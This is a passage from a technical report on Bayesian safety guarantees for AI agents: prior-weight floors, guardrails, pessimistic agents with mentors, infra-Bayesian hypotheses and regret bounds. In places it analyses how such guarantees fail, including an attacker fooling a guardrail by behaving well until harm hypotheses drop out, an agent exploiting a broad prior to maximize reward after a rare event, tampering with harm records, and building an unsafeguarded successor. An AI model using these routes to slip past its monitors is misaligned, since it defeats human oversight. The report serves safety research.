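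The floor cannot be higher in general. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, the prior contains only the truth and one alternative. The first bit has a 1 percent chance of being 1 under the truth and is certain to be 1 under the alternative, and all later bits are fair coin tosses under both. If the first bit is 1 and w is small, the weight of the truth drops to about w/100 and stays there.

The floor fails on topologically typical streams. The argument for this is analysis, not a published result. Suppose the truth is a fair coin, and the prior also gives positive weight to every stream that ends in 0s forever. After any finite string, a long enough run of 0s pushes the coin's posterior weight below the floor. The streams on which the floor holds are therefore nowhere dense, although with δ = 0.01 they have probability at least 0.99 under the coin.

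### Heeding the worst hypothesis on a list

An agent can use the floor without knowing which environment is true. It lists every hypothesis with a posterior weight of at least δw and finds the highest probability of harm that any of them gives to a proposed action. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true environment is always on the list, so the true risk never exceeds this maximum. If the agent rejects every action whose maximum is above 1 percent, then with the same probability it never takes an action with a true risk above 1 percent. In the example, the list can have up to about 105 million hypotheses.

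Averaging the risk over the hypotheses would not give this guarantee. If the true hypothesis has weight 10⁻⁸ and predicts certain death, while every other hypothesis predicts safety, the average risk is only 10⁻⁸.

Bengio and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for a guardrail that vets another agent's actions. Their list, adapted from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), includes every theory with posterior weight of at least α. The guarantee requires α to be below δw, so someone has to choose α without knowing w. The bound also applies to each action separately. As they note, 25 actions that each have a 10 percent risk of causing a death would cause at least one with probability 0.93.

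If the observations are independent draws from one fixed source, the bound needs only a single theory, the one with the highest product of posterior weight and predicted harm. After some unknown number of observations, the harm this theory predicts is at least as high as the true risk. This follows from Doob's theorem, whose exceptions have total prior probability zero and so can't include a true theory with positive prior weight. The argument doesn't carry over to uncountable classes, as Freedman's examples with an infinite-sided die show.

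The guardrails were tested on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers, which explodes if a reward is too high. The agent started with equal weights on 1,024 possible reward rules. The guarantee is sound, but for δ = 0.05 it would require α to be below about 0.00005. With very low values of α, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, the agent died often. For values in between, the guardrail did about as well as one that used the average risk.

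The list can also protect the process that records harm. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when the system records harm. They make the same predictions until the recording fails, so earlier data can't distinguish them. With a low enough α, both probably stay on the list. If the first theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

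### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) applies the same idea to an agent that plans for itself. The agent ranks environments by posterior weight and takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds β, say 0.95. It then follows the policy whose lowest expected reward across these environments is highest. Sometimes it lets a trusted mentor act instead, more often when the mentor seems likely to get much more reward than the agent would.

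They prove that if an event E has never happened, the agent will probably not be the first to cause it. Nobody has to tell the agent which events are bad. A program must be able to recognize E within certain limits on time and memory, and the class of environments must include every environment that a program can simulate within similar limits.

1. Let μ_E be an environment that matches the true one until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. It belongs to the class because it only adds a check for E.
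2. Until E happens, μ and μ_E predict the same data, so the ratio of their weights stays fixed. By Ville's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, the weight of μ_E doesn't fall below δ times its prior weight before E happens.
3. The environments that the agent ignores have a combined weight below 1 − β. If 1 − β is no more than this floor, the agent never ignores μ_E.
4. An action that causes E then has a worst-case value of zero. The agent chooses an action with a positive worst-case value, or calls the mentor if there is none.

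The probability of failure is therefore at most 1 − β divided by the prior weight of μ_E. Suppose w is 2⁻²⁰ and the check for E takes another 30 bits, so that μ_E has weight 2⁻⁵⁰. To keep the probability of failure below 1 percent, β must be within about 9 × 10⁻¹⁸ of 1. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act at first, so that the true environment gains weight before the agent takes over. This can help if w is small, but not if it is zero.

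Like Mentee, the agent eventually earns at least as much as the mentor and asks for help less and less, if the mentor's policy also has positive prior weight.

The safety theorem only concerns who takes the final step. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between "heads", which earns 1, and "tails", which earns 1/2. However pessimistic the agent is, "heads" becomes more common, and an observer eventually becomes 99 percent sure that the choices don't come from a fair coin. The theorem implies that when β is close to 1, the mentor probably makes the choice that finally convinces the observer. A mentor could likewise complete a catastrophe that the agent's earlier actions had prepared.

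Broad priors are useful to a pessimistic agent but can be dangerous for other agents. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies an agent that maximizes reward while staying close to a Bayesian model of trusted humans. For each program that might describe the humans, the prior includes another that behaves identically until some simple, unprecedented event and maximizes reward from then on. If this change takes 50 extra bits, the second program has about 2⁻⁵⁰ of the first one's weight, and data from before the event can't reduce that share. The agent can therefore wait for the event and then maximize reward for the rest of its life while diverging from the model by only about 50 bits in total, even though the humans might never behave that way. As a remedy, the paper proposes the imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, which gives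 each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the human gives it and uses the leftover probability to ask for help.

### When the prior omits the truth

If w = 0, the floor is zero, and the theorem about it is trivially true because every posterior weight is at least zero. No β below 1 is then high enough in Cohen and Hutter's bound.

For example, suppose a machine works for exactly 1,000 days and then explodes. An agent starts with five equally weighted hypotheses. Under each, the machine has a constant daily risk of exploding, which is 10, 1, 0.1, 0.01 or 0 percent. After 1,000 quiet days, the 10 percent hypothesis has a weight below 10⁻⁴⁶, and the 1 percent hypothesis has a weight of about 2 × 10⁻⁵. If the agent lists every hypothesis with a weight above 10⁻⁸, the most pessimistic one on the list predicts a 1 percent risk for the next day, when the true risk is 100 percent.

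In some engineering problems, w is positive by construction. In *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (2026), the unknown is one of finitely many equally likely locations. The controller is safe as long as the true location is on its list of candidates, and Ville's inequality bounds the probability of removing it before a deadline.

For open-ended problems, researchers disagree about whether the assumption is reasonable. Cohen and Hutter call it "innocuous" if the class includes every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) consider it implausible for an agent in the real world, because the world contains the agent itself and other systems at least as complex. Their objection is stronger against agents we could build than against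 idealized ones, because a practical agent can only consider environments much simpler than the world.

A prior can omit the truth and still include models arbitrarily close to it. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) calls a class of models misspecified only if the truth lies outside its closure, meaning that the models can't approximate it arbitrarily well. So if a coin's true bias is irrational, the class of coins with rational biases is not misspecified, even though a prior over that class gives the true coin zero weight.

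A prior that omits the true environment can still protect the agent for a while if it includes a close approximation. The following calculation, which is not a published result, gives an example. Suppose the true coin lands 1 with probability 0.501, and the prior omits it but gives weight w to a fair coin. Each outcome of a toss is at most 1.002 times as probable under the true coin as under the fair one, so any event in the first 1,000 tosses is at most 1.002¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 7.4, times as probable. With δ = 0.001, the fair coin's weight therefore stays above δw for 1,000 tosses with a true probability of at least 0.99, and the agent keeps taking a nearly correct hypothesis into account. For 10,000 tosses the factor is about 500 million, and the bound guarantees nothing.

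### Safety results that do not use the truth's weight

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, avoid assuming that the prior contains the true environment by measuring harm with the Bayesian posterior instead of the true process. They consider a predictor that learns to approximate this posterior and serves as a guardrail. Their theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, one that would let through serious harm. This bound is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss, multiplied by the factor by which training could increase that share. They argue that both numbers are small, because such harm would take many coordinated underestimates and training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its predictions. They leave open whether the posterior itself recognizes the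 relevant hazards, which anyone relying on the theorem for real-world safety would still have to determine.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) proves a safety result that holds after every history, even if the prior gives the true environment no weight. All true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as −L, where L is very large. The agent yields to a mentor whenever the highest expected value it could achieve is −1 or less. It also yields at random times, less and less often.

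The agent's universal prior includes environments that fit all the data so far but give a reward of −L forever once a certain simple event has happened. Suppose that event has just happened for the first time, and these environments have a combined probability of 2⁻³⁰. The agent's expected value is then at most 1 − (L + 1)/2³⁰. With L = 2³¹ this is below −1, so the mentor takes over. For the same reason, the agent's own planner is never the first to trigger an event if L is large enough compared with the length of the shortest program that recognizes the event.

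The prior weight w on the true environment affects only performance. In expectation, the agent defers because of low expected value on at most L ln(1/w)/(1 − γ) steps, where γ is the discount factor. With L = 2³¹, γ = 0.9 and w = 2⁻²⁰, this is about 300 billion steps. If w = 0, there is no limit, and the agent might defer forever.

The safety result is also narrow. If the environment causes the event by itself, the theorem implies only that the agent hands over control at that moment. Ebtekar and Cohen add that the mentors must avoid the catastrophe, even when they take over in the middle of someone else's plan. The agent also avoids beneficial novelties, and it might build a successor that lacks its safeguards.

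*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) uses a mentor but no prior over environments. It shows why an agent needs help with an example in which the agent must choose between two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent on its own has no way to choose well. The paper's agent asks the mentor in unfamiliar situations, on the assumption that what it learns carries over to similar ones.

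Both the number of questions and the agent's regret compared with the mentor grow more slowly than time. This regret includes the effects of permanent damage, because it compares the rewards the agent and the mentor would earn from the same starting point. But the guarantee weakens quickly as the number of values needed to describe a situation grows. With n values, the regret bound grows like time to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). If n = 10, then after a million steps the bound on average regret per step has fallen only by about half, ignoring constants.

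### Regret against a list of experts

Online learning, which Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi surveyed in 2006, offers guarantees that hold on every sequence. A learner makes yes/no predictions by copying one of N experts each round. It picks the expert at random, with probability proportional to e^(−ηm), where m is the expert's number of errors so far and η is a small positive number.

Let W be the sum of e^(−ηm) over all experts. It starts at N and never falls below e^(−ηm*), where m* is the best expert's final number of errors. If the learner's chance of an error in some round is p, then W shrinks in that round to at most e^(−ηp + η²/8) times its previous value. Combining these facts over T rounds, we find that the learner's expected number of errors is at most

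m* + (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

With 1,000 experts, a million rounds and η = 0.0074, the last two terms are each about 929, so the learner makes at most about 1,860 more errors than the best expert, in expectation. As with randomized calibration, this holds even if an opponent who knows the method chooses the sequence, provided the opponent can't see the learner's current random choice.

There is no failure set here that could have probability zero and still be topologically typical. But the guarantee only compares the learner with the experts, so a learner that takes a fatal action has no regret if they all approve it. Even if the best expert makes no fatal errors, the bound allows the learner about 1,860. Plaut and colleagues point out that regret in this sense, like asymptotic optimality, doesn't count irreversible mistakes against the learner.

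### Hypotheses that are sets of environments

In infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel presented in 2020, each hypothesis is a set of environments rather than a single environment. A hypothesis might be that one lever gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, another with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and that both probabilities can change every turn. The agent assigns no probabilities within the set. It chooses the policy with the best expected reward in the worst case, so it pulls the second lever and earns at least 0.4 per turn on average. The true environment doesn't need any prior weight of its own, provided it belongs to the set.

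In this example, the agent never switches to the first lever, even if that lever has done better for a long time. Aryal and colleagues consider this correct, since an adversary could be making the first lever look attractive. They acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the allowed probabilities would also choose the second lever.

In another experiment, one of two levers gave higher rewards but was a trap in some worlds, where it had a small chance of giving a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned no probability to being in such a world.

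| Worlds with a trap | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects a trap with probability 0.99 | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects a trap with probability 0.01 | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects a trap with probability 0.01 | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoids the worst outcome in the table, but this makes it perform worse when traps are rare. The experiment doesn't test what happens when the prior excludes the true environment, because even the badly mistaken Bayesian gives environments with a trap a prior probability of 1 percent. A pessimistic agent with an ordinary prior could have kept those environments under consideration and avoided the trap too.

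The topological results also apply to hypotheses that are sets of environments, though this is again analysis. For example, the environments in which some action always has a risk of at most 1 percent form a nowhere dense set, because we can change any environment far in the future so that the action becomes dangerous. Countably many hypotheses of this kind still cover only a meager set. A hypothesis about only the first million steps can cover a whole region of environments, but it allows any disaster afterwards, whatever the agent does.

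### Whether typicality should guide safety guarantees

Belot and Huttegger take opposite sides in the published dispute over topological size, which is about rational belief. The arguments below apply that dispute to safety guarantees and are this report's own analysis.

Topological typicality is a good reason not to infer that w is positive from the breadth of the prior. A prior can give positive weight to only countably many environments, and every countable set of environments is meager. Counting alone shows that almost all environments have zero weight. Topology adds that every environment with positive weight has zero-weight environments arbitrarily close to it. By Belot's theorem about forecasters, even learning to predict the next observation, which doesn't require positive weight, is possible only in a meager set of environments. Spreading the prior more widely also lowers the floor.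 If the prior treats a million environments equally, none can have a weight above one in a million.

The way Player II makes a learner fail in the Banach–Mazur game also resembles a real danger. An attacker who knows how a guardrail works and controls what it observes can behave well until the guardrail has ruled out every hypothesis that predicts harm on the next step, and then cause harm.

This plan can't work if the attacker's strategy is deterministic and starts out on the list, because a hypothesis that correctly predicts every observation never loses weight. But a strategy that simulates the guardrail may need a program as long as the guardrail's own. If that program is a million bits long, the strategy's weight under Solomonoff's prior is about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, and no practical list would include it. So a tiny w is a realistic worry for a system with intelligent opponents, and the game models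 it fairly.

However, the game puts no limit on Player II's time or resources, and it doesn't measure how often failures occur. One guardrail might fail in one deployment in a billion and another in half of all deployments, even though both fail in topologically typical environments. An engineer choosing between them needs an estimate of how likely the failures are.

Typicality also doesn't constrain what happens in finite time. Every residual set of environments has members that match a harmless environment as closely as we like for the first billion steps, so knowing that the true environment belongs to such a set doesn't help us predict those steps. For a system that will run for ten years, it is more useful to know how closely some listed hypothesis matches the true environment and for how long, as in the calculation with the two coins.

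Finally, typical environments are physically absurd. Even a policy of never switching the AI system on leads to catastrophe in them, so typicality can't be a reason to choose one safeguard over another. Aryal and colleagues have a better reason to doubt that w is positive, which is that other agents and systems too complex to model are ordinary features of the world. This also suggests using Ebtekar and Cohen's approach where possible, so that an omission from the prior reduces performance rather than safety.
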